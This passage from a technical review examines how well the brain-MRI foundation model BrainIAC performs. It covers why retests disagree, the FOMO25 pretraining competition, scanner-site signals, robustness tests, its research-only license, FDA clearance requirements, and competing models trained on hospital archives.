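To test whether a scan's score adds to the known factors, researchers can predict survival from those factors alone, then add the score and see whether predictions for new patients improve. Abler and colleagues did this with 1,152 patients from five Swiss hospitals and UPENN-GBM. They predicted survival at six months with radiomics models and deep learning models, and tested both on hospitals that had supplied no training data.

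| Information used | AUC, radiomics | AUC, deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Scans | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Scans, age and sex | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Age and sex predicted survival better than the scans did. Adding radiomics raised the AUC by 0.01, which was statistically significant but too small to matter much to a patient.

Scans were somewhat more useful for predicting who would die sooner over the whole follow-up. Abler and colleagues measured this with the C-index, the share of patient pairs in which the model gives the higher risk to the person who died first. Guessing scores 0.5. Age and sex scored 0.64, radiomics 0.66, and all three together 0.68. Even this gain might shrink if the model included the patients' general health and the extent of surgery, which the Swiss data lacked. In *MRI-defined patterns of infiltration and outcome in patients with glioblastoma*, for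 example, the pattern of tumor spread on MRI had no significant effect on outcome once the analysis included age, surgery and MGMT status.

A French study had a more favorable result for MRI. *Deep learning prediction of overall survival in glioblastoma patients using pre-chemoradiotherapy MRI* (Moreau, Desmonts and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether 175 patients would live at least 332 days. Scans alone had an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.826 for age, sex, general health and type of surgery. Combining them gave 0.864. The scans were taken just before radiotherapy and chemotherapy, when most of the patients had already had surgery, so they could show how much tumor was left, whereas BrainIAC's scans were taken before surgery. The French test set had only 37 patients, and the confidence intervals for the three AUCs overlap widely. The study excluded 42 people who were still alive or had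 been lost to follow-up, which probably removed many of the longest survivors.

Tak and colleagues introduced the survival task by suggesting that computer analysis of scans could improve on traditional staging. But in the preprint they compared BrainIAC only with other networks, and The Brighter Side of News describes only comparisons of that kind for the published version. Without a comparison against basic clinical information, it is unclear how much of BrainIAC's 0.72 a doctor could have matched using the patient's age alone. UPENN-GBM would have allowed a simple version of that test. Abler and colleagues had the age and sex of the 418 patients they used from it, and Astaraki and colleagues count 317 with a known MGMT status.

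## Why the test results disagree

BrainIAC's authors report better scores than most of the retests, and the retests also disagree with one another. With the same frozen encoder, Gulluk and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.805 for IDH mutations and a brain-age error of 7.33 years, while Wu and colleagues measured 0.583 and 19.40 years. The reason the authors' scores are better may not explain why these two frozen tests differ.

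### Freezing the encoder

BrainIAC's authors mainly fine-tuned it, and most retests froze it. To find out how much this choice matters, Wu and colleagues trained their own model, BrainDINO, both ways on the same scans:

| Task | Share of labels | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or normal (AUC) | 10% | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| | 100% | 0.850 | 0.872 |
| Mild impairment or normal (AUC) | 10% | 0.652 | 0.579 |
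| | 100% | 0.701 | 0.743 |
| Brain age (average error in years) | 10% | 7.33 | 6.24 |
| | 100% | 5.54 | 3.29 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped only with brain age, where it cut the error by 15% with a tenth of the labels and by 41% with all of them. The small gains in AUC were within the margin of error. With a tenth of the labels, fine-tuning made the model worse at recognizing mild impairment, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. For outlining gliomas, the frozen encoder matched the fine-tuned one with few labels and was slightly better with many.

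Age prediction may be different because a yes-or-no answer only requires features that differ between two groups, whereas an accurate age requires features that change steadily over a lifetime. Pretraining doesn't specifically reward learning such features. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

It is unclear how far these results apply to BrainIAC. Wu and colleagues trained BrainDINO with a method known for features that work well frozen, and they write that earlier brain MRI models typically need full fine-tuning to perform well. If they are right, freezing the encoder hurts BrainIAC more than BrainDINO, and their comparison puts BrainIAC at a disadvantage. But the effect on BrainIAC appears modest in the available figures. Its developers reported a brain-age error of 7.51 years with the encoder frozen and 6.55 years after fine-tuning on a fifth of the training data. If both figures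 come from the same test scans, freezing added about a year to the error.

Freezing the model is therefore a reasonable explanation for part of the gap between the authors' results and the retests, especially on brain age. It can't explain why two tests that both froze the model had errors of 7 and 19 years.

### One encoder, two set-ups

The best evidence that the set-up matters is that two versions of the BrainDINO paper report different brain-age errors for BrainIAC. An earlier version gave 7.50 years, close to what Gulluk and colleagues found, and the current version gives 19.40. Unless Wu and colleagues switched to different BrainIAC weights, the extra 12 years came from a change in the scans, their preparation or the training of the output network.

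The choice of output may be one reason the results disagree. BrainIAC's standard set-up keeps only the first of the encoder's 216 tokens as a summary. Gulluk and colleagues instead averaged all 1,200 tokens of their own encoder, and Wu and colleagues averaged BrainDINO's summaries of 128 slices. Wu and colleagues used BrainIAC's summary token when they measured how similar the models' features were, but neither team states which BrainIAC output it used to predict age or diagnosis.

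The following is inference. If a team averaged BrainIAC's tokens, the summary token would be only one of 216 in the average, and pretraining didn't directly train the other 215 to summarize the scan. Averaging might lose information, or it might add some, since each of the other tokens describes a different part of the brain. Gulluk and colleagues came close to the error that BrainIAC's developers published, which suggests that they used the standard output but doesn't prove it.

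Differences in how the scans were prepared may also explain the disagreement. Gulluk and colleagues corrected uneven brightness, stripped the skull and aligned each brain to an atlas, much as in BrainIAC's training. For BrainDINO's pretraining, Wu and colleagues stripped the skull, cropped each scan to the edges of the brain and resized it to a cube. This makes a brain 170 millimeters long and 140 wide appear equally long and wide, and a small brain fill as much of the cube as a large one. If BrainIAC received scans prepared this way, they looked unlike its training scans and lacked information about absolute size. Pang and colleagues showed that such mismatches can hurt performance when a change in preparation lowered an encoder's AUC from 0.75 to 0.64.

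The two teams also trained their age predictors differently. Gulluk and colleagues used ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimize

Σ (age − w·f − b)² + α Σ w²

where f is a scan's list of features, and α sets the penalty for large weights. A computer can solve this exactly in one calculation. Wu and colleagues trained a small two-layer network in many small steps, so the result depends on the step size, the number of steps and the scale of the features. Settings that suit BrainDINO's features could leave a predictor for BrainIAC's features half-trained.

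Running both set-ups on the same scans would show which of these differences matters, but neither team did so.

### What FOMO25 found about pretraining

BrainIAC may also have learned weaker features than its rivals because of its training method. The amount of data is an unlikely reason, at least in the comparison with BrainG3N, an encoder that Gulluk and colleagues pretrained on only about 10% more scans. The broadest comparison of training methods comes from FOMO25, a competition held alongside the medical-imaging conference MICCAI in September 2025.

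*Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* describes the results. Sixteen teams entered 19 models, and BrainIAC was not among them. Ten were in the Method Track, where every team pretrained on the same 60,529 scans of 11,187 people from 16 public sources. The other nine were in the Open Track, which allowed any pretraining data.

Each team adapted its model to three tasks: recognizing an infarct (tissue killed by a stroke), outlining a meningioma and estimating age. The organizers supplied few labeled cases and banned the use of any others. The stroke and meningioma cases came from hospitals in India, and the age cases from Boston. All the test scans came from routine care at Danish hospitals. The original slices averaged about 4 millimeters thick, much thicker than in most research scans. Teams submitted finished programs, which the organizers ran on a closed computer cluster,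 so nobody could tune a model on the test scans.

For comparison, the organizers trained two sets of networks from scratch, one on the same cases the teams had and the other on separate Danish scans.

| Task | Teams' labeled cases | From scratch, same cases | From scratch, Danish cases | Best Method Track model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarct (AUC) | 21 | 0.58 | 0.68 (80 cases) | 0.79 |
| Meningioma (Dice) | 23 | 0.09 | 0.24 (25 cases) | 0.26 |
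| Brain age (error in years) | 200 | 16.8 | 13.1 (200 cases) | 11.0 |

The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of pretraining, because it shows the best of ten entries on each task, chosen by test score. But 16 of the 19 models ranked above the networks trained from scratch on the same cases. Two even ranked above the networks trained on Danish scans, though only one of those leads was statistically significant. Pretraining therefore helps when a model is used at a new hospital with few labels, which supports the basic idea behind BrainIAC.

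The scores were poor. A Dice score of 0.26 means an outline is mostly wrong. The Danish patients in the age test averaged 49 years, with a standard deviation of 17. If their ages follow a bell curve, always guessing 49 would give an average error of about 13.6 years, only 2.6 years more than the best Method Track model's error. The Boston patients averaged 62, and guessing 62 for every Danish patient would give an average error of about 17 years. The network trained from scratch on the Boston scans had roughly the same error, so it may have learned little more than the Boston patients' average age.

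No training method won every task. The organizers sorted the methods into three groups:

- Local methods have the network fill in hidden parts of an image, as BrainG3N's encoder did.
- Global methods train it on whole scans or patients, for example by matching altered copies. BrainIAC's SimCLR belongs here.
- Hybrid methods combine the two, as BrainDINO's did.

Local methods tended to do better at outlining tumors than at recognizing infarcts, and hybrid methods tended to do the reverse. The best model for infarcts, from the team ashash, had a Dice score of only 0.003 for outlining meningiomas. Surprisingly, global methods ranked somewhat better on outlining tumors than on recognizing infarcts.

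The competition entry most similar to BrainIAC was McGill_PVG's SimCLR model. It came eighth of nine in the Open Track, with an AUC of 0.56 for infarcts, a Dice score of 0.015 and an age error of 18.0 years. The result is poor, but one entry isn't enough to separate the effect of SimCLR pretraining from the effects of the team's other choices.

Larger models performed at most slightly better, and longer pretraining did not meaningfully improve results. The Method Track winner, FOMO2JOMO, had 18.9 million weights, about a fifth as many as BrainIAC's encoder, and was trained on one graphics processor. Curia, an Open Track model pretrained on an estimated one million or more CT and MRI scans, came sixth of nine.

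These patterns are only suggestive. FOMO25 had one task of each kind, so a model that appears better at segmentation may only be better at segmenting meningiomas in thick slices. Each team also chose how to adapt its model. The team TUKE, for instance, trained only small LoRA corrections for infarcts and meningiomas but the full encoder for age. A team's rank therefore reflects its skill in fine-tuning as well as its pretraining.

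The competition makes it plausible that a model trained by another method would do better than BrainIAC on some tasks. But a difference in training method can't explain why BrainIAC's own scores vary so much between the retests.

### Test scans that a model has already processed

A network may do better on scans used in its pretraining. Gulluk and colleagues included every test scan in their own encoder's pretraining, and BrainIAC's pretraining may have included many of the same scans. At least seven of the test collections also appear in the data pool that Tak and colleagues list in their preprint: ADNI, PPMI, UPENN-GBM, UCSF-PDGM, IXI, OASIS-2 and one or both parts of ABIDE, a collection for autism research. Together these supply at least 21,758 of the 35,309 test scans, or 62%. The overlap with BrainIAC's pretraining data could be much smaller, because the pool also includes scans that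 Tak and colleagues used only for particular tasks, and the published version may have divided the data differently.

Overlap of this kind should raise BrainIAC's scores, so it can't explain the low ones. It doesn't explain the difference between the two retests either, because Wu and colleagues also drew most of their test scans from collections in that pool.

BrainDINO had a subtler advantage. Wu and colleagues excluded everyone in their test sets from its pretraining, but included some people from their training sets. In the autism task, 853 of the 956 people whose scans trained the classifier had also been in BrainDINO's pretraining, so the encoder had already been trained on images from that collection's scanners. This can't account for all of BrainDINO's success, since it also led on ADNI, which was not in its pretraining data.

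### Scanners that look like biology

Familiar scanners matter because a network can sometimes score well just by recognizing where a scan came from, as in the IDH test that combined scans from two hospitals.

In August 2026, Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested where this information comes from. The study used brain scans of 546 people from six sites in ABIDE-I, the first part of the autism collection. Rahbar ran each scan through three frozen copies of one network design. One copy had the weights of BrainSegFounder. Another had learned from CT scans, and the third had random weights and no training at all. A simple classifier then had to name the site from the network's features. Rahbar scored it by

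score = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

where K is the number of possible answers. Guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 1. With six sites, a balanced accuracy of 96% gives a score of 0.95.

| What the classifier received | Score for naming the site |
|---|---|
| Features from BrainSegFounder | 0.95 |
| Features from the CT-trained network | 0.93 |
| Features from the untrained network | 0.96 |
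| The scan itself, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels | 0.95 |

The site signal evidently came from the scans rather than from pretraining, and its patterns were coarse enough to show up in just 1,728 voxels. Sex, age and autism were much harder to predict, and none of the three networks scored above 0.41 on any of them. The result held at six other sites, and removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features left at least 95% of the site score. Differences in who the sites recruited therefore explain little of the site signal, unless they involve something that wasn't recorded, such as how much people moved in the scanner.

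Rahbar didn't test BrainIAC. Rahbar also left the skull in the images and skipped bias-field correction, so the images held clues that BrainIAC's preparation removes. But preparation alone doesn't seem to remove all signs of the scanner. Gulluk and colleagues stripped the skull and corrected the brightness, and a classifier trained on their encoder's features still identified the scanner's manufacturer with an AUC of 0.993 and its magnet strength with an AUC of 0.986.

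Removing site information from a trained model's features can harm its performance. Rahbar removed the directions that revealed the site from the features at all five stages of BrainSegFounder, and the Dice score for outlining brain structures fell from 0.84 to 0.18. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 0.83, so the directions that revealed the site also carried information about anatomy.

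The site signal also makes the 19.40-year brain-age error look stranger. Wu and colleagues took their scans from IXI, which covers adults, and from LONG579 and Pixar, which cover mostly children. Suppose half the test set were adults spread evenly from 20 to 80 and half were children from 5 to 9. A program that could only recognize which collection a scan came from, and guessed that collection's median age, would have an average error of about 8 years. Guessing the same age for everyone would give an error of about 22 years. If even an untrained network preserves the signs of a site, BrainIAC's features should have allowed an error closer to 8 years. The much larger reported error is further reason to suspect the set-up, though this remains an inference.

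Rahbar's study also shows how much chance can affect a small comparison. With one random division of people into training and test groups, a pretrained network beat the untrained one by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons on sex, age and autism. When the results were averaged over 50 divisions, only one lead of that size remained. Wu and colleagues used a single division for most of their tasks, including IDH mutation, so some of the gaps they found between models could also shrink if averaged over many divisions.

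### Simulated faults and real hospitals

The preprint's evidence that BrainIAC is robust to differences between scanners comes from simulated faults. Tak and colleagues changed the contrast by a factor of 0.5 to 2, and added uneven brightness and Gibbs artifacts at strengths from 0 to 0.4.

Wu and colleagues used the same ranges on the published version. To change the contrast, they raised each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power γ. With γ = 2, a bright voxel of 0.9 becomes 0.81, while a medium one of 0.5 becomes 0.25. They created the ripples of a Gibbs artifact by discarding the finest of the wave patterns that a scanner combines into an image. Under the strongest Gibbs artifacts, BrainIAC's AUC for sorting people into normal, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's groups stayed at 0.59, while BrainMVP's fell from 0.62 to 0.41. This agrees with the BrainIAC developers' claim of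 stability.

Stability is easy to achieve for the wrong reasons, though. Suppose a scanner makes every voxel a times as bright. The average μ and the spread σ also grow by a factor of a, so the standard scaling gives

(ax − aμ) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ

The network receives the same input as before, so a test with this kind of change measures the preparation, and any encoder would pass it.

In *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Subtle Medical, an imaging software company, found that BrainIAC's features were stable but not very useful. They compared five frozen encoders on knee MRI and on breast and thyroid ultrasound. BrainIAC's features hardly changed when the researchers altered an image's brightness or contrast or added noise, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.997 between the original and altered versions. Yet BrainIAC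 had the lowest AUC of the five on all four diagnostic tasks. For knee ligament tears it scored 0.695, compared with 0.955 for RadImageNet, a network trained on many kinds of medical scan. Fang and colleagues attribute much of the stability to input scaling, and they did not consider stability when choosing the best encoder.

BrainIAC wasn't meant for knee images, so its low scores on them are weak evidence about how it handles brain scans. But a high cosine can also mean that an encoder gives similar features to every image. Suppose every image's feature vector combines the same shared part, 10 units long, with a part of its own, 1 unit long and at right angles to all the others. The cosine between images of two different patients is then 100/101, or 0.99. BrainIAC was also the worst of the five at finding other images of the same patient, which is consistent with this explanation. If its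 features for brain scans are as similar, which Fang and colleagues didn't test, a predictor trained in small steps could have trouble distinguishing them. That might be part of what went wrong in the age test by Wu and colleagues.

Real hospitals differ in more than image quality. FOMO25 gives a rough measure of how much these differences hurt performance, because two of its tasks had nearly equal numbers of foreign and Danish training cases. For networks trained from scratch, using foreign cases instead of Danish ones raised the brain-age error from 13.1 to 16.8 years and lowered the meningioma Dice score from 0.24 to 0.09. Some of this loss came from the patients rather than the scanners, and changing a scan's contrast can't imitate a different group of patients. The Indian meningioma patients averaged 48 years old and the Danish ones 67, and the organizers note that the tumors' typical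 size and location may have differed too.

Few tests have measured how much accuracy BrainIAC loses at a new hospital. In the preprint, its AUC for predicting survival fell only from 0.68 to 0.62 on patients from other hospitals, though its pretraining may have included some of their scans. In the Bern benchmark, the best methods for predicting IDH mutations, which didn't include BrainIAC, mostly lost 0.05 to 0.15 in AUC when tested on another collection of scans. The Nigerian study used the scans least like those in BrainIAC's pretraining, and BrainIAC did no better than giving every patient the same diagnosis. But the classifier in that study was trained on Nigerian patients, and only a few dozen of them, so its failure doesn't show how much accuracy a working BrainIAC model would lose at a new hospital.

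## What stands between the model and patient care

However well BrainIAC scores, a hospital can't currently use it in treating patients, because its license forbids that.

### What the license allows

AIM-KannLab's repository contains most of what a research group needs to get started. Besides the weights, task versions and website mentioned earlier, it has the training code and a notebook that shows how to prepare a scan, extract its features and map the image regions that influenced a prediction. It also includes sample scans from UPENN-GBM and Pixar for practice.

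Mass General Brigham's *BrainIAC Research-Only License* (2026) lets people use, copy, modify and share the software for non-commercial academic research and education. Its unusually broad definition of commercial use includes clinical workflows, decision support systems and healthcare operations, so even a nonprofit hospital that gave its doctors BrainIAC's predictions for free would break the terms. Such a hospital, or a company that wanted to build a product, would need a separate written license from Mass General Brigham.

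The license also disclaims any warranty, including a warranty that the software is fit for a particular purpose. Even with permission, a hospital would need someone to take responsibility for testing and maintaining the model.

### Intended uses and missing scans

Kann said in Mass General Brigham's press release that BrainIAC could speed up the discovery of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) and the adoption of AI in medical practice. He told Hall (2026), in *A Closer Look at the Potential of AI Foundation Models*, that with the model doctors would be able to give patients predictions of a tumor's mutation, or of "the development of dementia or stroke", from routine MRI.

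The dementia and stroke predictions go beyond his team's tests, which covered recognizing existing impairment and estimating how long ago strokes occurred. Hall reports that the published version's average error on the stroke task was 38.87 days, somewhat lower than the roughly 50 days in the retest by Wu and colleagues.

BrainIAC uses four MRI sequences that all show structure, and it has yet to be tested on other imaging methods, including diffusion MRI and functional MRI, which tracks brain activity. Skull stripping removes the tissue outside the brain, so the model can't detect disease there, as Tak and colleagues acknowledge. A radiologist has to check the whole scan, so BrainIAC could help with particular questions but couldn't replace the radiologist's reading.

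### What a regulator would ask

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported a prospective trial, regulatory clearance or hospital deployment of BrainIAC. The tests described so far used existing scans. In a prospective trial, researchers would run the model on new patients' scans as they arrived and could check whether its answers improved those patients' care.

In the United States, a company selling a BrainIAC product would have to go through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency exempts some decision-support software from its medical device rules, but not software that acquires, processes or analyzes medical images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. BrainIAC analyzes MRI scans, so it can't qualify for the exemption.

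The FDA clears a device for a stated use, so the company would have to choose one task and define it in detail. For example, the Belgian company icometrix makes icobrain aria, which helps radiologists find swelling and small bleeds on brain MRIs of people taking certain antibodies for Alzheimer's disease. These antibodies target amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, and can cause these side effects, known as amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA).

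The table compares icobrain aria with a hypothetical IDH product. The details of icobrain aria come from its entry in AccessGUDID, a US government device database, and from a summary by the consultancy Innolitics.

| | icobrain aria | Imagined IDH product using BrainIAC |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | People taking anti-amyloid antibodies | Adults with a suspected glioma, before surgery |
| Scans | FLAIR and T2* gradient echo, from two dates | FLAIR and T1CE, from one date |
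| Answer | Presence, location, size, severity and change of swelling and bleeding | Chance of an IDH mutation |
| User | A trained radiologist who is also reading the scan | A radiologist or surgeon |

BrainIAC would be poorly suited to the task icobrain aria performs, because that software uses T2* gradient-echo scans to find bleeding and BrainIAC's training data didn't include that sequence.

The FDA cleared icobrain aria through its 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market (FDA, 2024). The agency put icobrain aria in Class II, the middle of three risk classes. The review took 237 days, according to the 510k Database.

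Alzforum's *AI to Spot ARIA?* reports that icobrain aria's clearance rested on a study in which radiologists identified both swelling and bleeding more accurately with the software than without it. The published tests of BrainIAC, by contrast, score the network alone. A network with a good AUC can still fail to help if doctors ignore its correct answers or trust its wrong ones. AccessGUDID still warns doctors not to base decisions about a patient solely on icobrain aria's analysis.

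A product that predicts IDH mutations would be harder to supervise than icobrain aria, because a radiologist can look at the swelling that icobrain aria marks and disagree, but can't see a mutation on a scan. The evidence would have to come from comparing the product's predictions with laboratory results on tissue, preferably from many hospitals, with the cutoff chosen before the comparison.

That would take far more patients than BrainIAC's authors had. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a study needs roughly

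n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

mutated tumors. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 246. If 21% of patients have the mutation, as in UCSF-PDGM, the study needs about 1,170 patients. (This is an illustration. The FDA sets no such figure for IDH products.) The preprint's test set had about 21 mutated tumors, which would give a margin of about 17 points.

The company would also have to keep the product unchanged. The FDA's 510(k) database lists no authorized change plan for icobrain aria, meaning that the FDA didn't approve any future changes in advance. Replacing the encoder in a product like this would probably require a new submission. A foundation model can make a second task, such as predicting survival, cheaper to develop, but the company would still need new evidence to validate that task, even with the same encoder.

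The FDA has cleared products built on foundation models. In January 2026 it cleared Aidoc's software for flagging urgent findings on body CT scans, which the agency describes in its summary as "foundation model-based", according to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*. The clearance covers 11 named findings. Aidoc reports an average sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 98% (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

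MedTech Dive's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* notes that developers and the FDA may find it hard to know how a third-party model works. BrainIAC isn't generative, but a company building on it would face a similar problem. The company would need to know exactly which scans BrainIAC was trained on to keep those patients out of its tests, and the preprint's description of its data doesn't make that clear.

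### Two models trained on hospital archives

BrainIAC was trained mostly on research collections. Two other American groups trained models on their own hospitals' archives. Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe NeuroVFM in *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models*, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Neuro-JEPA in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*.

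| | BrainIAC | NeuroVFM | Neuro-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining scans | 32,015 MRI | 5.24 million MRI and CT | 1.55 million MRI |
| Source | 16 datasets | Michigan Medicine | NYU Langone |
| Types of scan | T1, T2, FLAIR, T1CE | MRI and CT of the head and neck | T1, T2, FLAIR |
| Skull | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| Weights | Public, for academic research | Public, for non-commercial use | On request, for non-clinical academic research |

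Both newer models learned through JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which hides most of a scan's blocks, about 85% in NeuroVFM's case. A student network processes the visible blocks, and a small predictor learns to predict the features that a teacher network computes for the hidden ones. The network doesn't have to reproduce every voxel's brightness, as it would in reconstruction. JEPA also doesn't train the encoder to give altered copies of a scan the same summary, as SimCLR does, so it puts less pressure on the encoder to discard information such as size or side.

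Much of a skull-stripped scan is empty, and a network can waste effort on predicting nothing. Huang and colleagues therefore gave each hidden block a weight in the training formula:

weight = 0.1 + 0.9 × share of the block that is foreground

An empty block counts a tenth as much as a full one, and the weights are then rescaled to average 1. Parts of the network use a "mixture of experts" containing 16 small subnetworks, and each block passes through only six of them. This lets the network hold more parameters without using all of them at every step.

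The Neuro-JEPA team's comparison with BrainIAC matters because they report fine-tuning BrainIAC, which the retests discussed earlier did not do in full. When the models predicted age from 757 healthy people's scans, the average error was 2.78 years for Neuro-JEPA, about 5.4 for BrainIAC, and about 3.2 for a convolutional network trained from scratch. Across 41 comparisons on public datasets, Neuro-JEPA's average AUC was 4.4 to 6.4 points above those of BrainIAC and two other pretrained models, but only 3.7 points above the from-scratch network's. The from-scratch network therefore beat BrainIAC on average, by somewhere between 0.7 and 2.7 points.

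This is evidence against using BrainIAC by default when a group has enough labels to train its own network, but it isn't decisive. Huang and colleagues were promoting their own model. They also stretched the brains to fit an atlas, while the BrainIAC team kept each brain's size and shape, and fine-tuning may not fully make up for that mismatch.

BrainIAC did better than NeuroVFM in one group of tests, which included predicting who would progress from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease and how long glioblastoma patients would live. Its average C-index was about two points higher, although NeuroVFM's encoder stayed frozen.

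### Shared research scans or private archives

The first argument for training on research collections, as BrainIAC did, is access to the data. All three teams share weights in some form, but outsiders can't inspect the Michigan or NYU scans without an agreement, if at all. Another group can obtain many of the scans BrainIAC used, look for overlap with a test set, or repeat the training with a different method. However, collections such as ADNI and ABCD often require formal applications and strict agreements, as Cerri, Munk and colleagues (2026) note in *A large-scale heterogeneous 3D magnetic resonance brain imaging dataset for self-supervised learning*.

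Privacy is harder to protect with hospital archives. A head scan can show a recognizable face, and NeuroVFM's data preparation removes only the air around the patient. Kondepudi and colleagues keep the raw scans private and argue that releasing the weights shares what the model learned without the risk of leaking health information. Some risk remains, because trained networks can sometimes reveal details of their training data. But NeuroVFM has about 86 million weights for 5.24 million scans, or 16 per scan, so it can't have memorized most of them in detail. BrainIAC has about 2,700 weights per scan and could memorize more of each one, though most of its scans were already available to researchers with faces removed.

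Neither route is clearly better for diversity. A hospital archive contains the patients, diseases and imperfect images that a clinical tool would have to handle. NeuroVFM's developers tested it on 74 diagnoses from MRI and 82 from CT, far more conditions than BrainIAC's ten. But the archive reflects one health system's scanners and population. Neuro-JEPA's lead over NeuroVFM shrank from at least 5.3 points of AUC at NYU's main hospitals to about 1.6 at Massachusetts General Hospital, which Huang and colleagues cite as a limitation of training on a single system.

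Research collections cover more places, but their scans often come from healthy volunteers. Cerri and colleagues combined 910 public sources into FOMO260K, a downloadable collection of 260,927 scans from 55,378 people, about eight times as many scans as BrainIAC used for pretraining. Among sessions with a recorded diagnosis, 64% were of healthy controls. About 80% of the scans with scanner details came from Siemens machines, and 81% from 3-tesla magnets. Such a collection could still be of little help to a Nigerian hospital with a 0.3-tesla scanner. In *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI*, the frozen encoders from both routes did poorly on Nigerian patients.

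Models trained on the archives have performed well, though the archives' size may not be the main reason. When Huang and colleagues increased Neuro-JEPA's pretraining data from a tenth of the NYU collection to all of it, the average AUC rose by about 1.3 points. Their changes to the masking, network and training formula together added 6.3 points. Neuro-JEPA also beat NeuroVFM with less than a third as many scans. But even a tenth of the NYU collection is almost five times the size of BrainIAC's pretraining set, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with only 32,000 scans.

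The two hospital teams disagree about how much to clean the data. Kondepudi and colleagues argue for training on clinical scans with little or no curation, so that the data includes unusual cases. Huang and colleagues discarded about 5% of their scans for poor quality and found that adding 25,000 bad scans back to a smaller training set lowered performance.

An archive also includes radiologists' reports, which most research collections lack. Kondepudi and colleagues used a language model to turn the reports into diagnostic labels. NeuroVFM then reached an average AUC of 0.925 across the 74 MRI diagnoses, on patients scanned at Michigan in the year after the training data ended. That figure may overstate its accuracy on new patients because a split by date can put the same patient in both the training and test sets, as Huang and colleagues point out.

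Hollon's Michigan laboratory has already made more use of reports by training a conversational model, Neuro-VL, on 10 million volumes and their accompanying reports. Its accuracy was on average 23 points higher than NeuroVFM's across 17 groups of questions, and its weights are public.

Neither BrainIAC nor NeuroVFM, the other hospital-trained model, has been shown to improve patient care. Sidharthan (2026) reports in *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* that NeuroVFM still needs broader validation across health systems, and the model's developers list prospective evaluation in clinical workflows as future work.

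The choice between the routes may become less stark. Mamalakis and colleagues designed Alcmaeon to learn from one collection of scans after another. A network ordinarily loses earlier abilities when it trains on new data, so Alcmaeon identifies the parts that matter most for earlier scans and locks them before training on the next collection. After it learned from tumor scans, its error in reconstructing scans of healthy aging was about 35 times smaller than with an older method for preventing forgetting. In principle, a model like this could start with public research scans and then train inside one hospital after another, with only the weights moving between them. The study tested training on successive collections, but did not test moving a model between hospitals in this way.
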